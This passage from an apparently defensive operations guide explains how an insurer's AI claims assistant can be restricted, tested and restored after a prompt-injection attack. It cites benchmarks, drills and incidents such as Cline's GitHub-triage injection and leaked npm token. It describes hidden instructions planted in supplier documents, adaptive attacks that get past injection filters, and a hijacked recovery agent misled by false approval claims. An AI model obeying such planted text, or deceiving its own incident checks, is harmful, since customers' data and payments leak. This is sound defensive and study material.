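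The customer typed the requests openly and no hostile text came in through a document, so this was not a third-party injection. Press reports described no theft of data. The case shows that a company can withdraw the AI component and keep the service around it running. DPD's statement gave no figures for waiting times or unresolved problems, so we can't judge from it how well the remaining service worked.

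### What to tell customers and staff

A fallback works only if people know about it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends preparing and approving message templates in advance, for people inside and outside the organisation. For degraded mode, the insurer needs four messages, each in two versions.

| Subject | Customers | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| What is unavailable | The assistant can't open or change claims at the moment | Which tools are off, and that nobody may turn one back on to help a customer |
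| What may be out of date | The date of the help articles, and which topics to check with a person | Which sources are frozen, and which of the assistant's summaries not to trust |
| Where urgent cases go | The button and the phone option for anyone hurt, stranded or with damage still spreading | Urgent claims come first, however long others have waited |
| Requests already made | Anyone who asked for urgent help since 14:00 and has heard nothing should call now | A list of held requests, with the urgent ones to phone first |

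The last row is the easiest to forget. The assistant may have told a driver at 14:15 that a tow truck was coming, and the operator may have frozen that request at 14:22. The driver has no reason to call again, so staff have to call the driver.

Customers also need an honest estimate of the wait. At level 2, someone with a general question may prefer to come back tomorrow, which shortens the queue. The urgent option should appear before the estimate, because a person in danger who first sees a 45-minute wait may give up.

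The insurer can tell customers, without describing the attack, that it has limited the assistant as a precaution while it looks into a security problem. This is true and gives an attacker little help. Calling the restriction "maintenance", as Asana did for most of its connector outage, may lead customers to trust earlier answers they ought to check. These messages don't fulfil any legal duty to report a data breach.

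Staff also need a rule to guard against callers who try to deceive them. During the restriction, they should change bank details only after calling the customer back on a number that was on file before the attack began. If the queue is too long for callbacks, these changes can wait, because they are almost never as urgent as sending a tow truck.

Ordinary software should display the customer messages, and a person should send the staff messages. If the assistant wrote them, hostile text in its input could change the emergency number.

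## Testing whether the attack is contained and essential service continues

Once the insurer is at level 2 (read-only) and staff have taken over urgent claims, someone has to test both containment and service. The containment verdict covers whether the attacker can still do harm, and the service verdict covers whether customers who urgently need help still get it. Both tests are needed because either can pass while the other fails.

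### Why an average hides failure

In the AgentDyn benchmark, Li and colleagues measured how many user tasks an agent completed under attack and how many attacks succeeded. Their results include an example close to each of the four combinations of the two verdicts. The last column below, calculated from their figures, averages the share of tasks completed and the share of attacks that failed.

| Combination | At the insurer | Nearest test result | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Average |
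|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained and serving | Tow trucks arrive and nothing leaks | Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 53.4% | 9.0% | 72% |
| Contained but not serving | Nothing leaks and no tow truck arrives | GPT-4o with CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Serving but not contained | Tow trucks arrive while bank details leak | GPT-4o with no defence | 55.5% | 37.8% | 59% |
| Neither | Bank details leak and no tow truck arrives | GPT-4o with PromptGuard2, a text filter | 20.8% | 27.2% | 47% |

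The agent with CaMeL was safe because it did nothing useful, and a switched-off assistant would also score 50%. The undefended agent carried out more than a third of the attackers' instructions and still scored higher. Changing the weights wouldn't solve this, because in any average a high enough service score can offset a leak. The insurer therefore sets separate pass marks for containment and for each essential workflow.

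A test should measure containment and continued service in the same runs. The undefended agent completed 55.5% of tasks and obeyed 37.8% of attacks. From these rates alone, the share of runs in which it both completed the task and resisted the attack could be anywhere from 18% to 56%.

The insurer also has to test the service during an attack, because a test without one can miss a large drop in task completion. With the PromptGuard2 filter, the GPT-4o agent completed 60% of tasks without an attack and 20.8% under attack. When the filter detects an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including the information that the task needs.

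### Measures and formulas

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Time to enforced block | Time when the slowest tool refuses a trial call − time of the alert |
| Attack success within the mode | Attacks that had a forbidden effect ÷ attacks attempted |
| Bypassed calls | Forbidden calls that took effect ÷ forbidden calls sent |
| Protected completion, for each essential workflow | Tasks finished correctly with every security condition met ÷ tasks started |
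| Answers within the waiting limit | Callers answered in time ÷ all callers, including those who hung up |
| Wrong or stale answers | Wrong or out-of-date answers ÷ answers checked |
| Backlog | Customers waiting at the start + new contacts − contacts finished − customers who gave up |

**Time to enforced block** is the time to decide plus the time to switch. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), published by OpenAI, gives a switching time for the company's Control Room system, which can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The delay comes from caching, which the system needs to handle the volume of requests. If the insurer's software also caches permissions, the tester should send a forbidden call right after a permitted one, when the cached permission has the most time left before it expires.

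Deciding whether to halt a process can take much longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both limits apply to the same job, it could run for 30 minutes and 35 seconds after an alert.

Even a very fast switch to degraded mode may come too late for the first attack, so it mainly protects against later ones. In a controlled test in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), an injection took under 20 seconds to bring an AI security tool to the point of giving the attacker control of its computer.

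**Bypassed calls** need a test that doesn't depend on fooling the model. A good model may ignore every planted instruction, leaving the executor with no forbidden calls to refuse. The tester should therefore send forbidden calls straight to the executor. The test passes only if none of them takes effect, because even one proves that a route is open.

Testers should measure **attack success** from the records of the mail server, the bank and the claim system, and should also check replies to customers for planted content. An AI judge that reads the conversation is less reliable. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, compared AI judges with human judgement on 219 items. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 for a committee of judges but 0.53 for a single judge, which tended to miss successful attacks.

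**Protected completion**, which Ma and colleagues also measured, excludes unsafe work from the count of successes. The insurer counts an urgent claim as a success only if the employee opened the right customer's file, chose an approved firm and sent exactly one request.

**Waiting times** must include customers who hung up. Otherwise a queue so long that people abandon it would improve the result.

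### Why uptime, total chats and satisfaction mislead

At level 2, the assistant can have 100% uptime during an hour when it can't order any tow trucks. The number of chats it answers can also stay high, because most customers have general questions.

The share of tasks finished isn't a much better measure. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested two open models in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. They made tools return errors, wrong values or nothing at all, in proportions taken from public bug reports. The agents still completed 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the setup, but their average score for work quality fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

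That average counted unfinished runs as zero, but the score still dropped by 57% among runs that finished both with and without faults. An AI model did the scoring, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios with faulty tools. The best passed 105 and the weakest 77. Most failures were confident answers based on wrong tool results, which a monitor that only watches for crashes would have missed.

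An overall satisfaction score can hide poor service to a small group. Suppose that in a peak hour, none of the insurer's 60 stranded drivers with urgent claims are satisfied, but 90% of its 540 other customers are. The overall score is 81%, which could be mistaken for the effect of ordinary delays. If the stranded drivers don't fill in the survey, the score is 90%. Customers also can't report a data theft they don't know about.

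### How many trials are enough

Suppose the insurer runs 300 independent attacks at level 2 and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is r, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

This 95% upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. If 10 hostile items arrive each day, a 1% success rate would mean about one successful attack every ten days.

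The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. A filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o mini agent, but 28% succeeded after *AutoDojo* adapted them. More trials with the fixed attacks would have lowered the bound without revealing this weakness. The insurer therefore needs a second test in which a skilled person or program sees what happened to each attempt and revises the attack. This test produces a record of what the tester tried and for how long, which can't be converted into a success rate for all attackers.

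The 300 trials also have to be independent. If the insurer runs 30 different texts ten times each, it may learn little from the repeats. In the worst case, it has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10%.

Large studies have the same problem. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied interruptions to an agent's write actions. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux, but all of them reused 96 recorded model responses, which contained only 42 distinct proposals. Xu therefore treats the matching results as a sign that one system behaves consistently, not as two independent confirmations.

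The service test needs an interval too. Suppose staff correctly finish 188 of 200 urgent test claims, or 94%, and the insurer requires at least 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.94, n is 200, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 0.932 ± 0.034, or about 90% to 97%. The lower end is 89.8%, so the test doesn't quite show that the service meets its 90% minimum.

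One more finished claim would have raised the lower end to 90.4%. The insurer should plan a larger test and fix its size in advance, because adding claims until the figure passes makes it easier for an inadequate service to pass by luck. With 400 claims and the same 94% rate, the lower end would be 91.2%.

Somebody should also look into the 12 failures. If most of them involve one repair firm that doesn't answer its phone, the insurer can fix the problem without another calculation. A 94% rate means that at the peak, three or four people an hour don't get the help they need. The insurer's management has to decide whether 90% is an acceptable minimum, because no statistical test can determine that.

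### A drill from start to finish

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, hands-on drills that test containment and measure response times, and simulated prompt injections. It sets no pass marks. The insurer could run its own drill as follows:

1. Write down the pass marks, and name somebody who can stop the drill if real customers begin to suffer.
2. Set up fake customers, a test bank account, an outside email address that the insurer owns, and a mailbox that stands in for the repair firms.
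3. Run the test tasks in normal operation, because some of them will fail even without an attack.
4. Plant harmless test injections in an upload, an email, a help article and the assistant's memory. Each asks the assistant to send a different code word to the outside address, so any code word that arrives identifies the route it took.
5. Let the analyst on shift receive the alert and order the level, while an observer records the times.
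6. Send forbidden calls to every tool from an old conversation, a new conversation and a queued job, and try the old tokens directly. Record when each attempt first fails.
7. Switch off some tools while the assistant is using them, then look for missing or duplicate requests.
8. Replay recorded urgent claims with the names changed. Staff use their normal screens and telephones, and colleagues play the customers.
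9. Repeat the test at peak load.
10. Remove every planted text, using a list made at the start, so that nobody later mistakes one for a real attack.

Some detectors react mainly to harmful wording and may miss a harmless test injection. If no alert comes at step 5, the drill leader should record the miss and trigger an alert by hand. For the tokens in step 6, SANS suggests asking how long it would take to rotate every credential and when the organisation last actually did so.

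AgentCheck is a useful example of how to replay tasks. It records the real tool responses from one run and reuses them in the next, where it can replace a response with an error or an old value. But once the agent acts differently than it did in the recorded run, later calls go to the live tools. In the insurer's drill, such a call could send a real tow truck to a fake customer, so every tool needs a safe target.

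Step 7 matters because when an action is interrupted, it may be unclear whether it happened. In Xu's tests, simpler setups repeated 117 of 200 actions after a crash or a repeated request. The full system, which kept a durable record of each action and had the receiving system recognise duplicates, repeated none. When Xu turned off the step that checks the receiving system after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but the outcome remained uncertain in all 100 cases. An insurer that checks only for duplicate tow trucks could therefore miss a driver who may have no truck coming.

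The safer system also ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest one. It did not mark an action as complete without evidence, so when Xu introduced failures in writing evidence, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. A system like this could pass a test with ten claims and still be too slow for a peak hour, or stop because a log is full.

**Testing peak load** with 600 callers an hour is expensive. A half-size drill needs 11 employees and 300 callers an hour, 30 of them with urgent claims. The queueing formula used to plan staffing then gives an average urgent wait of 1 ÷ (110 − 30) hour, or 45 seconds, compared with 22 seconds for the full team. The smaller drill is therefore slightly too strict on waiting times, which is safer than being too lenient.

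The drill also has to run long enough for the queue to build up. With urgent claims first in line, a new caller with a general question would wait about 15 minutes after one hour at level 2 and about 45 minutes after three hours. If the limit is 30 minutes, a one-hour drill would pass even though a three-hour attack would exceed the limit. Working through 200 urgent claims at the peak rate takes three hours and 20 minutes, which is long enough for the drill to show the wait exceeding the limit.

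### What published drills and benchmarks leave out

Published drills of a complete degraded mode are hard to find. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes the US government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents, held in 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours practising sharing information and working together in a simulated incident. The exercise was useful preparation, but it didn't test whether a switch works or whether a customer gets an answer.

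In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* cited a source who said banks were making backup plans to keep operations running if they had to shut down an agent, which is evidence of planning but not of test results.

Some research on containment does not address whether service continues. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) builds incident response into an agent's own software. The software detects an incident, has the agent contain and repair the damage, and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Each of these parts succeeded more than 90% of the time. After the repair, however, the software tells the agent to abandon the user's task, which is sensible for a compromised task but leaves someone else to finish it.

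Several benchmarks from 2026 come closer to measuring both sides:

| Test | What it covers | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn (Li and colleagues) | Injection attacks and completed tasks | 60 tasks, 560 attack cases |
| *INFUSE* | Injection attacks, and completed tasks with and without them | 40 tasks, 56 attacks, 19 models |
| MCP-Injector (Iannillo and colleagues) | Faulty tools and quality of work, with no attacker | 1,350 runs |
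| AgentCheck (Mazumder and Lia) | Faulty tools, including stale values and altered tool descriptions | 120 scenarios, five agents |

Two more benchmarks have features that suit the insurer. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents with timeouts, request limits and incomplete responses, but it has only five customer support tasks, with two trials in each setting. *SecRespond* (2026) tests AI agents that clean up after a break-in. Its checklist rightly scores whether business software is still running normally separately from whether the attacker's address is blocked.

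These benchmarks test agents on separate tasks, with no queue of customers, no staff who take over the work and no incident that lasts all afternoon. A queue can turn a loss that looks minor in a benchmark into a large one. In the insurer's normal peak hour, a 10% fall in the tasks that the assistant completes would send 42 more contacts to staff, who have room for 40, so the backlog would grow until the assistant recovered.

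Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are relatively weak against the newest models and that their benchmark is still far from real conditions. An operator can use benchmarks to rule out a poor design before building it, but needs a drill with the organisation's own staff and tools to find out whether its service would continue during an attack.

### The insurer's scorecard at level 2

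After the near miss with 200 urgent claims, the insurer planned a new test with 400 fresh ones, split between two sessions of three hours and 20 minutes each. All 22 employees worked both sessions at full peak load. As before, the figures are invented.

| Part | Measure | Required | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Alert to enforced block, slowest tool | 5 minutes or less | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Pass |
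| | Forbidden calls that took effect | None | 0 of 240 | Pass |
| | Successful attacks, 300 different fixed texts | None | 0 | Pass |
| | Successful attacks by a tester who revised them for two days | None | 0 | Pass |
| Urgent claims | Protected completion | 90%, including the lower end of the interval | 380 of 400: 95% (92.4% to 96.7%) | Pass |
| | Answered within 10 minutes | 99% | 400 of 400 | Pass |
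| General questions | Wrong or stale answers | 5% or less | 24 of 300: 8% (5.4% to 11.6%) | Fail |
| | Wait for a new caller at the end of a session | 30 minutes or less | 50 minutes | Fail |
| | Customers waiting at the end of a session | 80 or fewer | 133 | Fail |

Level 2 passes on containment and on urgent claims, the only workflow the insurer classed as essential. It fails on general questions. Reporting only "six of nine passed" would be accurate but unhelpful, because the insurer's response depends on which three failed. If even one forbidden call had taken effect, the insurer could not approve level 2 until it had closed that route, however short the queues were.

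The failure on general questions calls for more staff and better content rather than a weaker block, since most of these callers can wait until tomorrow. Restoring the live document connector would let the assistant answer more questions, but it would also give hostile text a way back in.

The insurer approves level 2 for use during an attack, on two conditions. First, it removes from the reviewed copy the pages that led to most of the wrong answers, mainly storm notices and price lists, so that the assistant passes those questions to staff. If this shifts 8% of the assistant's 220 general answers an hour to staff, they will receive about 18 more contacts an hour, or 278 in all, which takes 28 people to handle.

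With only 22 people, general callers would then face a 30-minute wait after a little over 80 minutes at level 2. The other condition is therefore that the claims manager has six more trained people answering contacts within 80 minutes of the order. If they aren't available, the insurer offers general callers an appointment for the next day and keeps the restriction in place. It tests general questions again before counting that part of the service as working.

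## Returning to normal operation

Level 2 (read-only) costs the insurer money every hour, so somebody will soon ask when the assistant's tools can be restored. The operator should lift each restriction separately, once the insurer has evidence that the danger it guards against has passed.

### Conditions for lifting each restriction

| Restriction | The insurer lifts it when | How staff check |
|---|---|---|
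| Document source off | The route that let the hostile text in is closed, and no stored copy remains | Repeat the searches that found the garage's price list, in the index, caches and memory |
| Memory off | Everything that the affected conversations saved is gone | Look for entries dated after 14:00 |
| Credential revoked | The tool has a new token with no more access than it needs | Try the old token directly against the service |
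| Write or outbound tool off | Staff have traced every action the tool took since 14:00 and reversed what they can | Compare those actions with records outside the assistant |
| Job held in a queue | A person has matched it to a genuine request | Call the customer or read the claim file |

Before lifting any restrictions, the insurer repeats the original attack and variants of it, then reruns the service test. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) also recommends penetration tests, attempts to reproduce the attack and red-team exercises before recovery begins. Some risk remains even if no attack succeeds in these tests, as the bound on attack success showed.

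Cline, which makes an AI coding agent, learned why the old token needs a direct test. It used Claude to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone could post a report, and Claude could run commands, so a hostile title could have led it to run an attacker's code and expose Cline's publishing credentials. A security researcher reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and made it public on 9 February. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline removed the automation within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages. The management page showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

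Eight days later, a third party used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. The altered version was available for about eight hours. It installed an unwanted but legitimate program and did nothing more harmful. Cline now checks the credential itself after each replacement.

### What clearing a conversation leaves behind

Closing a hijacked conversation removes the hostile text from what the model reads next, but it doesn't undo emails sent, payments made or records edited during the attack. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes restoring an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. It found that few systems can undo outside effects. An agent's software has to record which actions followed from which information as they happen, because nobody can reliably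 reconstruct this later.

Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state can cause new harm. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. Bob controls a service that the agent calls after the transfer, and he uses it to crash the agent. The restored agent has no memory of the payment and sends it again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a second transfer. None of the 12 agent frameworks in the paper's survey guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

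Restoring a snapshot can also bring back credentials that were no longer valid. The same paper cites a case in which single-use tokens reappeared after a snapshot of a password store was restored. The insurer should therefore retest its old tokens after any restoration.

The hostile text may also still influence the model through working data that the server keeps to save time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit in which such data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. An insurer whose supplier runs the model should ask how to clear this data.

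### Finding and reversing unauthorised changes

Cline's audit is a good model for finding changes. It covered every release since 21 December 2025, when the vulnerable automation went live, not only those since the public disclosure. Staff compared each release with the source code or with a record of an authorised publishing run.

The insurer can match each write action since 14:00 to a customer's request or an employee's decision, using records that the assistant couldn't edit. Urgent claims alone produce at least 60 write actions in a normal peak hour, or about 22 between 14:00 and the move to level 2 at 14:22. At three minutes each, one person could check those in a little over an hour. If an attack had run unnoticed for three weeks, there could be thousands of write actions to check.

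*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent doing the repair must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Few of the insurer's write actions meet all three.

| What the assistant did | What staff can do | What may remain |
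|---|---|---|
| Changed an address | Put the old one back | Post already sent to the wrong address |
| Added a note to a claim file | Remove it | Decisions that staff based on it |
| Sent an email | Ask the recipient to delete it, and warn the customers affected | The recipient's knowledge of the contents |
| Placed a payment | Withdraw it before the 18:00 batch, or ask the bank to recall it later | Money that the bank can't recover |

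Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools from 20 tool servers. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they rated only 31 as exactly reversible and put 115 in the most severe of five classes, which includes sending information to outsiders. These ratings are rough drafts. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI help and agreed with only 75, mostly preferring a more severe class for the rest.

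In their experiments with files, restoring a complete snapshot also erased legitimate edits made after the agent's change. The insurer could lose legitimate edits in the same way if it restored all its customer records to 13:59. Staff should restore only the affected field, and only if nobody has changed it since. If somebody has, a person needs to decide which value is right.

### Software that diagnoses an agent's drift

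Sorting through an agent's actions is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In August 2026, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, trained a small model to find where a larger agent had drifted from its task. Starting from a suspected point, the small model works backwards through the agent's steps in five roles:

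1. Decide whether the step served the user's task.
2. If not, list what the agent changed and what it read unnecessarily.
3. Name the applications involved, so that the software can fetch their documentation.
4. Sort the changes into reversible and irreversible.
5. Roll the conversation back to before the drift, or pass the case to a person.

The system checks the agent's steps in reverse order and stops after finding several in a row that fit the task. If the agent only read things during the drift and the cause is gone, rolling back the conversation is enough. If the cause is still there, such as a hostile email in the mailbox, the agent also needs a warning to ignore it. If the agent changed anything, the system sends the case to a person.

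El Hamraoui and colleagues tested the first two kinds on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, by inserting a malicious instruction into the agent's history. The figures below are the shares of task goals the agent met.

| Agent and kind of drift | No drift | Drift, no recovery | Trained small model | Larger model in the same role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, cause gone | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
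| GPT-4o, cause still present | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, cause still present | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

Recovery restored most of GPT-4o's performance without drift, but the test is small, and GPT-4o's score without drift differs by seven points between the two rows. The results also exclude cases that the system wrongly sent to a person. A separate detector has to supply the suspected starting point.

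For the insurer, the main limitation is that the system reverses the conversation but not the agent's actions. It could help staff list suspicious changes, but a person should check how it sorts them. Training raised the small model's quality score for judging reversibility only from 0.72 to 0.78, the smallest gain of any role except one where the model was already nearly perfect.

### AIR: letting the agent repair its own incidents

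AIR, the incident response system by Xiao and colleagues, repairs damage to the outside world where it can. Developers write a rule for each type of incident in a simple language. The rule's *trigger* names the tool whose use activates it, its *check* describes the harmful result in ordinary English, and its *remediate* part lists the steps for containment and recovery.

One rule covers an agent that copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. Each time the agent uses the tool that runs Python code, it checks the folder and its recent history to decide whether a sensitive file is there. If so, it deletes the copy and confirms no others remain. It then writes a new rule that blocks future plans to copy files from system folders into user folders.

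The tests used GPT-5 in three kinds of agent: one that wrote and ran code, one that did household tasks in a simulation, and one that used a browser. The totals below sum the published results for each category and include only tasks in which the agent caused an incident.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented by a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 considered repairable | 535 (94%) |
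| Household | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

However, AIR checks for an incident only after the action has happened. For the code agent, 18 of the 25 incident categories could not be repaired, including deleting sensitive files or posting them online. Those categories accounted for 445 of the 567 incidents. Sending an email containing customers' bank details would also be impossible to repair.

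The written recovery steps helped. Without them, the repair rate fell from 92% to 81% for the household agent and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent. The 98% counts only detected incidents. The new rules also prevented repeat incidents. When Xiao and colleagues ran a sample of tasks three times, the code agent had 54 incidents in the first run, 6 in the second and none in the third. Because the tasks were the same each time, these results are only weak evidence of how well the rules would work against an attacker who changes approach.

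AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but it made them take 40% to 44% longer. Rules that GPT-5 wrote from examples detected 85% to 96% of incidents, but some of the rules specified impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

**The agent handling the recovery may be hijacked.** In AIR, the same agent causes the incident, judges whether it happened, repairs it and writes the new rule. A hostile document could contain an instruction to email customer data and a false claim that the customer had approved the email. An agent that followed the instruction might well believe the claim when it checked for an incident. If that happened in half of all attacks, a detection rate of 94% would fall to 47%.

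The published tests don't measure this, because they contained no text written to deceive the checks. AIR detected 11 of the 12 incidents in "induced text", the category closest to prompt injection, and repaired 10. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning and suggest referring uncertain cases to a person, but a deceived agent may not be uncertain.

AIR also needs the agent's tools for its repairs, so at level 2 it could repair almost nothing. Turning the tools back on for the cleanup would give a hijacked agent another chance to use them. An attacker could also try to make the agent write a rule that blocks tow trucks.

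El Hamraoui and colleagues require that the drift can't influence the recovery software, but they don't test whether their model meets this requirement. CoSAI warns that AI tools for investigating incidents can become targets too, and suggests running them in isolation. The insurer can still use AIR's best idea by writing recovery steps in advance. Ordinary software should detect incidents from the bank's and mail server's records, staff should carry out the repairs, and a person should approve any new rule.

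### When the cause stays uncertain

The insurer may never learn how the hidden lines got into the price list. Microsoft advises responders not to stall until they are certain. The insurer can close a route without understanding it:

- Rebuild the document index from a copy made before the earliest trace of the attack.
- Have a person check every supplier's file before the assistant can read it.
- Replace every credential the assistant could reach, including those with no sign of misuse.
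- Keep payments and changes to bank details with staff.

Waiting longer is useful only if the insurer expects to learn something. Under the invented costs used to choose a level, level 2 was worth keeping while the chance of a working attack was above about 2.2%. That chance won't fall with time alone, and another 24 hours at level 2 costs up to $48,000. The insurer should set a date for the decision. If the investigation has stalled by then, the insurer can reopen the assistant with narrower permissions, or make the restriction permanent and hire staff to handle the extra work.

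### The order of return

| Step | What returns | What still limits an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reviewed sources | Answers from checked documents, if the assistant was at level 3 or 4 | Reviewed text, no write actions and no outbound channels |
| 2. Live reading | The document connector and customers' uploads | No write actions and no outbound channels |
| 3. Reversible write actions | Claim notes and priority tags, with the old values saved | No outbound channels |
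| 4. Irreversible actions and outbound channels | Email to repair firms first, then other email, web requests and address changes, with payments last | Only the standing safeguards |

The insurer restores live reading before the write actions so that it can see whether hostile text still reaches the model. If the model obeys such text, the executor will refuse the forbidden call and record it. Address changes belong in step 4, even though staff can reverse them, because a cheque may go to the wrong address before they do.

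At each step, the insurer starts with 5% of conversations, chosen at random, then moves to 25% and finally to all of them. It also writes down beforehand what will make it go back:

- **Return to level 2 at once** if any forbidden action takes effect, or if the assistant tries to read a stranger's record.
- **Go back one step** if the executor refuses forbidden calls in two unconnected conversations, or if more than 5% of checked answers are wrong.

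The analyst on shift can order either without approval. The incident commander and the claims manager must both agree to move forward, in line with CoSAI's advice to get leadership approval at key stages of recovery. CoSAI also recommends deciding which capabilities matter most, restoring them in phases against set criteria, and adding monitoring, logging and scheduled reviews. The percentages and durations here are illustrative, since CoSAI gives none.

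**Business priorities can change this order.** If the insurer can't find enough staff for several more days, restoring the tools for urgent claims may be more important than restoring live documents for general questions. The insurer could then restore the tow truck request before step 2, as long as the assistant reads only reviewed documents and the executor sends a fixed message to contracted firms. The customer's message is still untrusted, but it can't change the recipient or add another customer's details. A manager may move a step earlier for this kind of reason but shouldn't waive its conditions.

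### Microsoft's three stages and watch periods

Microsoft's approach to fixing AI incidents has three stages, which the insurer could apply as follows:

| Stage | Microsoft's aim | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Reduce active harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters and restricting access | Quarantine the price list and move to level 2 |
| Next 24 hours | Look for wider patterns and extend the protections, using automation to cover thousands of related items | Search every supplier's files for similar text, and trace the 30 affected conversations |
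| Fix at the source | Update classifiers, adjust models and change the system | Check suppliers' files before indexing, and issue narrower tokens |

The first two stages allow time for the last one, so it has no deadline. Microsoft regards lists of blocked inputs as a losing strategy in the long run, because attackers adapt. The insurer therefore shouldn't reopen the document connector just because it has blocked the garage's file.

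Microsoft also recommends a watch period after each stage. A model can respond differently to the same input, so one successful test is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary software patch. As with the attack tests, the insurer needs about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 100. At the peak rate of 600 contacts an hour, that takes ten hours with 5% of contacts and two hours with 25%. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 would take ten times as long to detect, so the insurer should keep watching closely after it has fully reopened.

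A fixed run of safe actions can be far too short to show that an assistant has recovered. The SafeHarness software described earlier can restore tools after five safe actions in a row, but an assistant that misbehaved in one action out of ten would pass that test 59% of the time.

The watch period may also be quiet only because nobody attacked, so the insurer should keep planting harmless test injections during it and check that the monitoring catches them.

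### Reopening too early or too late

Cline shows how an organisation can believe it has finished recovering when it hasn't. The opposite mistake is to leave a temporary restriction in place so long that staff start using unapproved tools. An employee who pastes a claim into a personal chatbot sends customer data out by a route the insurer's restrictions don't cover.

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT provides the closest evidence. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions. They suspect people used them mainly on private devices and home networks, since many employers prohibit such tools. Bonabi and colleagues report that searches for virtual private networks, one such tool, returned to their earlier level once the ban ended. Search data can't show how many people used the tools to reach ChatGPT for work.

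Surveys also suggest that some staff would use AI without permission. Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned* reports on 1,017 US desk workers who already used AI. If their employer banned it, 28.3% said they would keep using it and another 14.5% said they might. At the 28.3% rate, about six of the insurer's 22 staff would keep using it. In a PagerDuty survey covered by TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'*, two in three office workers had knowingly used AI that company policy didn't permit.

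*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an IBM study in which one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of unapproved AI. Organisations with a lot of unapproved AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average, though they may also have had weaker security in other ways.

Lifting a restriction won't stop employees from using personal AI tools, however. Dynamic Business reports a Gartner survey from early 2026 in which 88% of employees with an approved AI tool also used personal ones for work, mainly to save time. None of these sources measured what staff do during a temporary restriction after an attack, so they don't show how soon staff start looking for alternatives.

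The insurer can make public chatbots less tempting by giving staff an approved model with no tools and no customer data, for jobs such as rewording a letter. It should tell staff when it will next review the restriction, and measure visits to public chatbots before and during the restriction. A sharp rise is a reason to improve the approved option or speed up the investigation, but not to restore the email tool before it has met its conditions.
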